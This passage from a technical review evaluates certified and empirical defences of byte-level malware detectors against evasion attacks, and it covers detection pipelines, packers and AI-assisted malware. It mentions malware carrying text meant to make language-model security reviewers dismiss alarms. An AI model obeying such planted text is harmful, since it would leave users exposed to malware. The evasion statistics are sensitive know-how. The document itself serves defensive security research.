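| Displaced code, up to 1% of the file | 89.5% | 67.5% | 42% | 35.5% | 12.5% | 1% |
| Instructions replaced or reordered in place | 18% | 8% | 9.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Added content from benign programs, verdicts only | 24% | 45.5% | 4% | 1.5% | 1% | 1% |

Displacing code changes bytes in many places, so DRSM's one-block certificate does not cover it, and any protection is observed but unproven. In tests, the attack's success rate still falls from 89.5% against MalConv to 42% against DRSM with four windows and 1% with 20. Saha and colleagues suggest that the changes are spread over several windows and so influence each vote less.

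Lengthening the DOS header is the most successful change against the four- and eight-window detectors. Saha and colleagues consider it part of their threat model, but it inserts bytes before the end of the file, which their proof does not cover.

Changes to header fields succeed slightly more often with eight windows (17%, or 34 files) than with four (10%, or 20 files). The paper's tentative explanation is that the altered positions cover more windows in the eight-window version. This seems unlikely, because a program's headers normally take up a few kilobytes at most and fit into the first window of either detector. The eight-window detector's first window is shorter and contains less other evidence, so the header may count for more in its vote. Chance could also play a part, since the counts are small.

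Header changes may evade DRSM because some short files have only one vote. With more windows, more files have a second vote. Switching one of two malicious votes then produces a tie, which leaves the verdict unchanged.

With 20 windows, seven of the eight full-knowledge attacks succeed on exactly two of the 200 files (1%). The detector may be very robust, with the same two files borderline from the start, or the attacks may not have worked properly against a detector made of many separate networks. Two successes in 200 files are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%.

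The benign-content attack was weak in these tests. It evaded MalConv on only 24% of files, compared with 76 to 99% in the tests by Huang and colleagues, whose attackers could also see scores. An 80 KB program fills one of DRSM's 24 windows, so adding 2 MB of benign content would fill the other 23, which could easily outvote the window containing the program. The attack's 1% success rate against 24 windows therefore doesn't show that DRSM protects against additions of that size.

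### Why the non-negative network is weak against header changes

Non-negative MalConv resists appended bytes better than ordinary MalConv, but header changes evade it on 54 to 58.5% of files, even when the attacker sees only its output. These attacks succeed mainly because most of them overwrite bytes, while the model's intended guarantee covers additions. Overwriting can remove a sign of malice, and a network without negative weights relies entirely on such signs. Different header changes succeed at similar rates, which suggests that many of the files were close to the detection threshold and that almost any header change was enough to evade detection.

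Non-negative MalConv may not have been monotone even for additions. Gibert and colleagues left it out of their tests because they could not reproduce its published results. The original weights and code are not public, and a version provided for a malware-evasion competition is faulty because its training used a softmax, which turns the difference between the malicious and benign outputs into a probability. A feature that adds 0.2 to the malicious output and 0.9 to the benign output therefore makes the file look less malicious, although both weights are positive.

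Saha and colleagues describe a MalConv that also ends in a softmax, and a non-negative version that restricts only the last layer's weights. If their network has the same fault, that would explain why appending bytes alone evaded it on 23.5% of files and adding benign content evaded it on 45.5%.

### Chunk voting and a mismatched baseline

Gibert and colleagues attacked their chunk-voting detector, a masking detector and a version of RS-Del on 500 malicious files of up to 1 MB. The attacker could see the detectors' scores but not their weights. The table shows the share of files still detected after the attacks, with MalConv as the base classifier and 512-byte chunks. The last column gives the share that, according to the paper, the chunk-voting certificate guarantees.

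| What changes | MalConv | Masking | RS-Del version | Chunk voting | Chunk voting, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.8% | – |
| 10,000 bytes of filler or appended data | 85.0% | 90.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section | 35.6% | 49.2% | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Ten added sections of benign content | 26.2% | 24.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
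| New bytes in lengthened gaps between sections | 22.2% | 25.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| A combination of these changes | 33.0% | 25.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

Chunk voting withstands these attacks far better than ordinary MalConv, and most of that protection is certified. The certified shares are slightly too high, because the condition for insertions can require one vote too few and ignores changes to the headers. Observed detection never falls below certified detection; if it did, the proof or the program would be wrong.

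This comparison uses a version of RS-Del that deletes 3% of the bytes instead of the published 97%, so the results do not show that chunk voting is more robust than RS-Del as published. At 3%, every copy contains almost the whole file, including almost all of the attacker's bytes. A given run of ten consecutive bytes survives intact in about 74% of copies, compared with fewer than one in a trillion at 97%. The 3% version is therefore much easier to evade with an attack that depends on exact byte sequences, and it certifies no edits.

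The running times suggest that the 3% is not a misprint for the share of bytes kept. On an ordinary processor, 20 copies took 0.274 seconds with deletion and 0.288 seconds with masking, which does not shorten the file. For AvastConv, another base classifier, the times were 1.28 and 1.41 seconds. If deletion had removed 97% of the bytes, it should have been much faster than masking, unless the software padded the copies back to full length.

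The attacks were also weaker than they could have been. MalConv detected 22.2% of files after the gap attack, which lengthens the gaps between sections, but 33.0% after the combined attack, which does the same and makes several other changes. The combined attack's search probably failed to find the best contents for so many altered bytes.

The benign-content test also favors chunk voting, because Gibert and colleagues limited the added content relative to the file's size. No chunk-voting certificate can hold against an addition as long as the original file. Since 93.4% of the files were certified against the content they received, at least that share must have received less than their own length. In RS-Del's tests, by contrast, Sleipnir2 files typically received about eight times their length.

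### Tests that adapt to the defence

An adaptive attack takes account of how the defence works. A valid certificate covers every attack within the certified radius, whether adaptive or not, but the weight an observed success rate deserves depends on whether the attack was adaptive.

Huang and colleagues went furthest in adapting attacks to the smoothed detector. They changed the two attacks that use the model's weights to target the smoothed vote instead of a single run of MalConv. The large gap between their direct and transferred results shows how much the choice of target matters. Their benign-content attack needed no change because it uses only scores, but its direct version still missed evasions that the transferred version found.

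Gibert and colleagues note that an adaptive attacker could target chunk voting by adding enough benign content to win the majority. In a separate test with payloads of increasing size, detection fell significantly once the payload was as long as the original file. This weakness follows from majority voting, so a better base classifier could reduce it but could not restore the certificate.

In their 2026 study of multi-stage systems, where several detectors work together, Ponte and colleagues found that better-informed attackers evaded the whole system more effectively and exposed weaknesses that tests of single detectors had missed.

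In *EXE-Bench*, the largest recent comparison, Ponte and colleagues optimised altered versions of 5,000 malicious files to evade ordinary detectors, then tested smoothed detectors on all the altered files rather than attacking those detectors directly. The changes ranged from a rewritten DOS header to megabytes of added benign content. A score of 1 means that a detector caught every altered file at every edit distance.

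| Base classifier | Whole file | Random deletion | Chunks of fixed length | Fixed number of chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Smoothing lowers the score of the two stronger networks and raises that of the two weaker ones. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the added benign content shifts the vote toward benign, since many copies or chunks then consist largely of harmless material. Direct attacks on the smoothed detectors could lower their scores further. Ordinary BBDnn may score high partly because it reads only the first 100 KB, which excludes much of the added content.

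These scores do not contradict the certificates. The score averages detection over edit distances of up to several megabytes. If the scale ended at 3 MB, the first 137 bytes would make up less than 0.005% of it, so a perfect guarantee within that radius would have almost no effect on the score. The benchmark left out certified accuracy because it required too much computation. The different threshold rules for ordinary and smoothed detectors may also have affected the scores.

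*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* avoids some of these problems. It attacks all nine of its defence models using the same set of malicious files, all of which every model detected before the attack. It reports attack success at false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, along with the share of unaltered malware detected and the resources needed for training. A comparison of smoothed detectors could use the same design.

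Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. Giri and colleagues conclude that code rewriting significantly weakens ordinary detectors, but in their tests only the added random noise did so. Their text also gives the undefended detection rate at the highest noise level as 86.97%, which is the figure for malware that had not been rewritten. Their table gives 84.14% for rewritten malware.

In their test, ordinary MalConv flagged 100% of the malware when 40% of the bytes were randomly corrupted, but its accuracy fell to 65.54% because it also flagged most benign files. Judged by attack success rate alone, it would have seemed perfectly robust.

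### Adversarial training as an alternative

Adversarial training means training a detector on altered malware so that it learns to recognise such changes. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) applied it to raw-byte detectors in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*. According to Gibert and colleagues, the training data included weaker versions of three attacks: replacing instructions in place, displacing code and appending bytes.

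This approach can target large changes that no byte certificate covers, such as displaced code. The detector also needs only one run per file, while RS-Del needs hundreds or thousands. But the training offers no guarantee, even against the attacks it includes, and a very different attack may still work. It can also reduce ordinary detection. Saha and colleagues report that training against one appending attack left malware detection rates between 84.4% and 90.1%.

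Adversarial training is also slow. According to Ponte and colleagues, the fastest published version took 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, or about 46 hours per pass, and the slowest took months. RS-Del took about 1.5 hours per pass on the VTFeed training set of about 223,000 files, though on different hardware. *EXE-Bench* left adversarial training out because it takes so long, so it provides no direct comparison with smoothing.

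A designer could combine the two methods by adding altered malware to a certified detector's training data. The proofs for random deletion and chunk voting would still hold, because they assume nothing about how the base classifier was trained. Certified radii might shrink if the votes became less one-sided, but the detector might cope better with changes its certificate doesn't cover.

### Where there is proof and where there is only a test result

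The table sorts the main kinds of change by the evidence for each defence. "Proved" applies only to files whose certificate is large enough. For chunk voting, it also requires the corrected margins and fixed chunk boundaries.

| Change | Random deletion | Chunk voting |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 58 overwritten bytes in the DOS header | Proved at a deletion rate of 99.5% | Proved |
| 10,000 bytes appended in one block | Not proved, and tests of larger changes conflict | Proved |
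| About 17 KB of displaced code | Not proved, and tests show a modest benefit | Not proved, but tests of DRSM show a large benefit with many windows |
| Benign content several times as long as the file | Neither proved nor observed | Neither proved nor observed |

A defender can rely on the proved entries even if attackers improve their methods. The observed benefits are less reliable, especially DRSM's resistance to displaced code, which was tested on 200 files per detector and against attacks that were not designed to win a majority of its windows. An attack that spreads its changes across windows to sway the vote could do considerably better.

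Some informative tests are still missing. One would attack RS-Del at a deletion rate of 99.5%, where its certificate covers the header changes but the base classifier receives only one byte in 200. Another would compare RS-Del with chunk voting on the same files and at the same false positive rate, with additions from a few bytes to several times the length of the program.

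## From a certified classifier to malware detection in use

Antivirus products combine several kinds of detection, so a certificate for one static model covers only part of the product. How much the certificate protects users depends on how the product combines that model's output with those of the other detectors, and on how often the changes made to real malware fall within the certified set.

### The stages of a detection pipeline

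| Stage | What it examines | What a small edit to the file can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Known byte patterns in the file | Break the pattern |
| Reputation | Where the file came from, who signed it and how many people use it | Turn a known file into an unknown one |
| Static models | The file's bytes, or features computed from them | Change the score, but not the verdict within a certified radius |
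| Emulation and sandboxing | What the program does on a simulated processor or an isolated machine | Change any part of the behaviour |
| Behaviour monitoring | What the program does on the user's own computer | Change any part of the behaviour |

Products differ in which stages they use and in what order. *Talos and the evolving threat landscape* (2025), a presentation by Cisco's threat researchers, lists blocking, behaviour analysis and reputation as the kinds of detection they build for the company's products.

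Behaviour monitoring can also catch attacks that involve no malicious Windows program. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Huntress investigated in June 2026. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials, ran a script that mapped the network's users and computers, and copied data out with legitimate cloud tools. A language model had apparently written the script, which matched no signature because it was a one-off. A certified detector for PE files would not have examined it, because a script is not a PE file.

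### When a certificate carries over to the whole product

Let f be a certified static detector and g a sandbox, each returning 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Suppose f flags a file x with a certified radius of 137 bytes.

If the product raises an alarm whenever either stage does, its verdict is max(f, g). For every file x′ within 137 edits of x, f(x′) = 1, so the product raises an alarm regardless of the sandbox's result, and the certificate for f also holds for the whole product.

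Now suppose the product releases a flagged file if the sandbox finds nothing harmful, so its verdict is min(f, g). An attacker changes 20 bytes, and the program stays idle during the sandbox run. The static detector f still flags the file, as the certificate guarantees, but the sandbox verdict g is 0, so the product releases the file.

An uncertified stage has a radius of zero. If both stages have certificates for the same kinds of edit and agree on the original file, their radii combine as follows.

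| How the product decides | Radius of a malicious verdict | Radius of a benign verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Either stage can raise an alarm | The larger of the two | The smaller of the two |
| Both stages must agree before it raises an alarm | The smaller of the two | The larger of the two |

A sandbox-based detector can hardly have a useful byte radius, since one changed byte can alter everything a program does. Huang and colleagues suggest randomly deleting entries from recorded sequences of system calls instead of bytes from the file. The deletion would happen after the program has run, so the detector would not have to run incomplete programs. But the radius would be measured in changes to the record, and a single edit to the file could change the record by more than the radius.

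Some products may add scores instead of combining verdicts. Suppose the final score is 0.8 times the share of malicious votes plus 0.2 times the sandbox's score, and the alarm goes off at 0.5. In the worst case the sandbox's score is zero, so the vote share must be at least 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. For a file with 4,000 unanimous votes at a deletion rate of 99.5%, this reduces the radius from 137 to 93 bytes. With a weight of 0.5 for each stage, the radius would be zero.

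The order of the stages also matters. If a fast, uncertified model can clear a file before the certified detector examines it, an attacker only has to fool the fast model. The guarantee holds only if the certified detector examines every file that earlier stages have not flagged.

False positives add up when any stage can raise an alarm, so vendors have a reason to let one stage overrule another. A certified detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% could add 500 false alarms per 100,000 benign files. A vendor might have a language model review the alarms and dismiss the doubtful ones, but malware could fool that reviewer too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists malware already in use that contains text meant to get past security systems based on language models. A 100-character sentence takes 100 insertions, so it could fit within a radius of 137 bytes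 and still cause the reviewer to dismiss a valid alarm.

A product can safely overrule the classifier when a file's cryptographic hash (an exact fingerprint of its contents) is on a list of hashes of known benign files. Changing even one byte of a malicious file changes its hash, but not to one on the list, so an attacker can't use this exception to evade detection.

### Signatures and the 128-byte measurement

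A YARA rule usually contains a few strings of text or bytes and a condition on how many of them must be present. When Huang and colleagues tested commercial rules, 83% of the matches were triggered by fewer than 128 bytes.

An attacker who overwrites all of those bytes normally removes the match, but a much smaller change is often enough. If a rule requires all of its strings, changing one byte in one of them removes the match. If any one string is sufficient, the attacker has to change every string that matched.

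Many signatures are therefore fragile, and a certified detector could back them up. If it flags a file with a radius of 137 bytes, it also flags any version in which an attacker has overwritten the bytes that produce one of these shorter matches. The product then still detects the edited file, as long as an alarm from either stage is enough. This is probably the best practical argument for a budget of about this size.

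However, the 83% refers to matches, not files, and a file can match several rules. Suppose three rules match 60, 80 and 100 bytes of the same file, with no overlap. Overwriting all 240 bytes would exceed the radius, but changing one byte in each match might be enough to break all three.

The measurement also doesn't show that 128 bytes is a realistic limit for attackers. It describes how much of a file the defender's rules depend on, which has little to do with how much an attacker can or would change. An attacker without access to a commercial rule set doesn't know which bytes the rules depend on, and so has a reason to change as many as possible.

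A short signature is not always easy to remove. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a Cisco Talos toolkit for finding malware that uses or targets AI systems. One clue it looks for is the internet address of a language-model service, such as api.openai.com. That address is only 14 bytes long, but changing one of them to avoid detection would cut the malware off from the service. The attacker would have to hide the address in a form that the program can restore, which takes more thought than overwriting an unused byte.

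### Packed programs

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small piece of code that restores the program in memory when it is run. Legitimate developers use packers to shrink or protect their software, and malware authors use them to hide the contents of their malware from static analysis.

Packing changes nearly the whole file. If packing shrinks a program from 250,000 to 100,000 bytes, the edit distance between the two files is at least 150,000, because their lengths differ by that much. A detector can certify the packed file, but if the attacker encrypts the same program with a new key, most of the encrypted bytes change and the old certificate no longer applies.

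Malware in use is often packed, though good figures are scarce. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists many groups and malware families that have used packing but gives no rate. In the EMBER2024 dataset of Joyce and colleagues, 99,235 files have a tag that identifies a packer, equal to about 6% of the malicious files. That is a minimum, because the tags come from antivirus labels, which often omit the packer.

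Some packers are also private. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* links a ransomware group IBM tracks as Hive0163 to several private crypters, tools that encrypt malware to hide it. A detector's training data is unlikely to include many files from such tools.

A static model can learn to recognise the packer instead of the malware. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani and colleagues (2020) tested this with programs they packed themselves with widely available commercial and free packers. They found that packed files keep some information that helps a classifier, but that this information does not necessarily reflect what the program does. If the benign and malicious training files use different packers, a classifier can do well by telling the packers apart.

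*Packing induced bias in deep learning malware classifiers* reports a similar problem in a neural network that classifies programs converted into images. At first, adding packed benign files to the training data helped the network recognise benign programs, but its results then became unstable. It performed well only on packers it had seen in training.

A certificate cannot reveal that a detector treats every file from one packer as malware. Nearly all reduced copies of such a file may get the same vote, which produces a large certified radius. The detector would wrongly label a benign program from that packer as malware, and the certificate for that verdict would still be valid.

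A product can try to unpack files before classifying them, but the certified radius then applies to the unpacked program, not to the file that the attacker distributes. To unpack a file, the product has to recognise the packer or run the program until it unpacks itself. Simple classifiers that Joyce and colleagues trained to identify 32 packers had an average precision of only 0.21, so for a typical packer, most of the labels they assigned were wrong.

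### Recompiled and model-written malware

Recompiling a program can change tens of thousands of bytes, and Mirai's developers were already varying their compiler settings in 2019. Language models make larger changes easier, because they can rewrite the source code before the attacker compiles it. Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* reports that the security company Kaspersky warned that attackers can use models to rewrite malware in other programming languages or for other processors. A rewritten program may share almost no long stretches of bytes with the original, so a byte certificate for the original offers no protection against it.

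Attackers already use malware that language models helped to write. Kaspersky attributes part of the code in a 2025 campaign against hotels to language models. In early 2026, during a ransomware attack, IBM found a script called Slopoly that had given the attackers access to a server for more than a week. Its extensive comments and carefully named variables suggested that a model had written it.

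IBM also concluded that a separate tool had probably generated the script by filling in values such as a session number and a server address. Two copies of a program that differ only in such values may be fewer than 137 edits apart. Slopoly is a script, so the detectors in this field would not read it, but Windows malware made in the same way is a realistic case in which a small byte radius would help. The radius would not help if the attacker packed each copy separately.

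Models can also add harmless-looking code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, used in attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of model-written code that does nothing for the attack. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. If a detector votes over pieces of a file, filler of this kind could change the majority from malicious to benign, just as content added from benign programs can.

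Malware that calls a language model while it runs is a separate development. The 2025 edition of Google's report lists five families with some connection to AI and distinguishes experiments from real use.

| Malware | Role of AI | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | A model rewrites the malware's own source code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes scripts during the attack | Experimental |
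| PROMPTSTEAL | A model writes commands that collect information and documents | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools on the infected computer search it for secrets | Observed in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | The malware contains text aimed at AI-based security systems | Observed in operations |

PROMPTFLUX is the only one of the five that the report describes as rewriting itself. One version was meant to replace its entire source code every hour. But in the samples Google analysed, its author had disabled a self-update function, and the malware could not yet compromise a device or network. Google's 2026 update adds HONESTCUE, a family that also requests code from a model to avoid detection. The update describes such uses of AI for obfuscation as often experimental.

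The lack of observed self-rewriting malware doesn't show that models can't rewrite malware. Attackers may have little need for this, since a packer already changes most of a file without contacting an outside service.

When malware uses an AI model only to supply commands, its file on disk stays the same, so a static certificate for that file remains valid. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that chooses its next action from a fixed menu by a vote among up to four models. The copy Cisco Talos examined had placeholder access keys, and the researchers never saw it run against a real target. The file is 16.4 MB, so a detector that reads only the first 2 MB would examine about an eighth of it.

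Nobody can reliably say what share of malware a model wrote or rewrote. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 files, but its definition is broad enough to include cryptocurrency miners that merely have "ChatGPT" in their filename. Counts can also be too low. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, explains in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026) that compiling a program removes the comments that often show a model wrote it. She adds that she has not knowingly analysed malware written entirely by AI in her current job, which focuses on advertising fraud.

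### Evasive files and new families

A certificate for a malicious file is useful only if the detector flags that file, so the detector's performance on difficult malware limits what it can protect. EMBER2024 provides two tests of this performance, but Joyce and colleagues used an ordinary feature-based detector with no certificate.

The table compares three groups of malicious files, each mixed with the same 303,000 benign files. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to 1 if the detector can find nearly all the malware with few false alarms. A detector that guessed at random would score roughly the share of malicious files in the mixture.

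| Malicious files | Number | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test files | 303,000 | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| Families absent from the training data | 2,709 | 0.899 | 0.01 |
| Files that all antivirus products missed at first | 6,315 | 0.572 | 0.02 |

Part of the drop occurs because there are fewer malicious files, so the same number of false alarms has a larger effect. Another measure, the chance that the detector ranks a random malicious file below a random benign one, does not depend on the proportion of malicious files. It rises from about 0.3% for ordinary files to 4.6% for those that antivirus products missed, roughly 15 times as high.

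The missed files are harder for the detector than the new families, even though they make up a larger share of their mixture than the new families do of theirs. The test may understate the difficulty, because the dataset leaves out files that only a few antivirus products flagged. Among Windows programs, the 64-bit ones were the hardest. A detector trained only on 64-bit programs scored 0.465 on the missed files, while one trained and tested on programs for Microsoft's .NET platform scored 0.854.

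Researchers could run the same test on a certified detector. Joyce and colleagues could not publish the files, but they released each file's fingerprint and code for downloading the files from VirusTotal. The most useful result would be the share of the 6,315 missed files that a byte-level detector flags and certifies at a fixed false positive rate.

### Drift over time

Malware and ordinary software both change, so a detector trained on old files gradually becomes less accurate on new ones, a problem called drift. Drift can be small over a few weeks. The detector still classified the ordinary EMBER2024 test files well, although they first appeared 1 to 12 weeks after the training period. But drift can be severe over several years, as it was for RS-Del and ordinary MalConv, whose F1 scores fell on files from 2019 to 2022.

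False positives can be as much of a problem as missed malware. When Saha and colleagues tested a MalConv model on newer benign programs, it wrongly flagged 12.22% of them, or roughly 1,900 files. On VTFeed, where half the files are benign, its accuracy was 98.91%, so its false positive rate was at most about 2.2%.

Saha and colleagues suggest that companies had updated their software for newer versions of Windows. The source of the files may also have contributed, since the new ones came mostly from download sites and the VTFeed files came from VirusTotal. Some of the "new" files may not be new. The paper's example from its list is PDFCreator 0.7.0, an early release.

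A certificate concerns one file and one fixed detector, so drift doesn't invalidate it, but drift can make more of the certified verdicts wrong. If an outdated detector flags a new benign program with a certified radius of 137 bytes, the program's developer cannot clear the alarm with any update of 137 bytes or fewer.

To bring the false positive rate back down, a vendor can raise the score at which a copy counts as a malicious vote. Fewer copies of real malware then reach that score, so certified radii shrink and the detector misses more files. Retraining on recent files avoids some of this loss, but the vendor then has to certify the new detector from scratch. A certified detection rate from a few years ago is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector works now.

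### Use by vendors and public bodies

Huang et al. and Saha et al. tested their certified detectors on collected files. Neither paper reports a commercial product that uses such a detector or a public body that requires one. This omission is weak evidence about current practice, because both papers date from 2023 and vendors keep the details of their products secret.

Microsoft's Defender uses monotone models, which provide a related guarantee. They suit a commercial product well because they need only one run per file and address the bulk additions that attackers find easy to make.

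A vendor could use a byte certificate in a similar role, as an extra alarm alongside signatures. It could certify known malware in its own laboratory and give customers only the voting detector, so their computers would not have to calculate a radius. The detector would then flag variants within the certified radius, apart from sampling errors in the vote. Random deletion would still require many runs of the model for each scanned file, while chunk voting would need much less computation.
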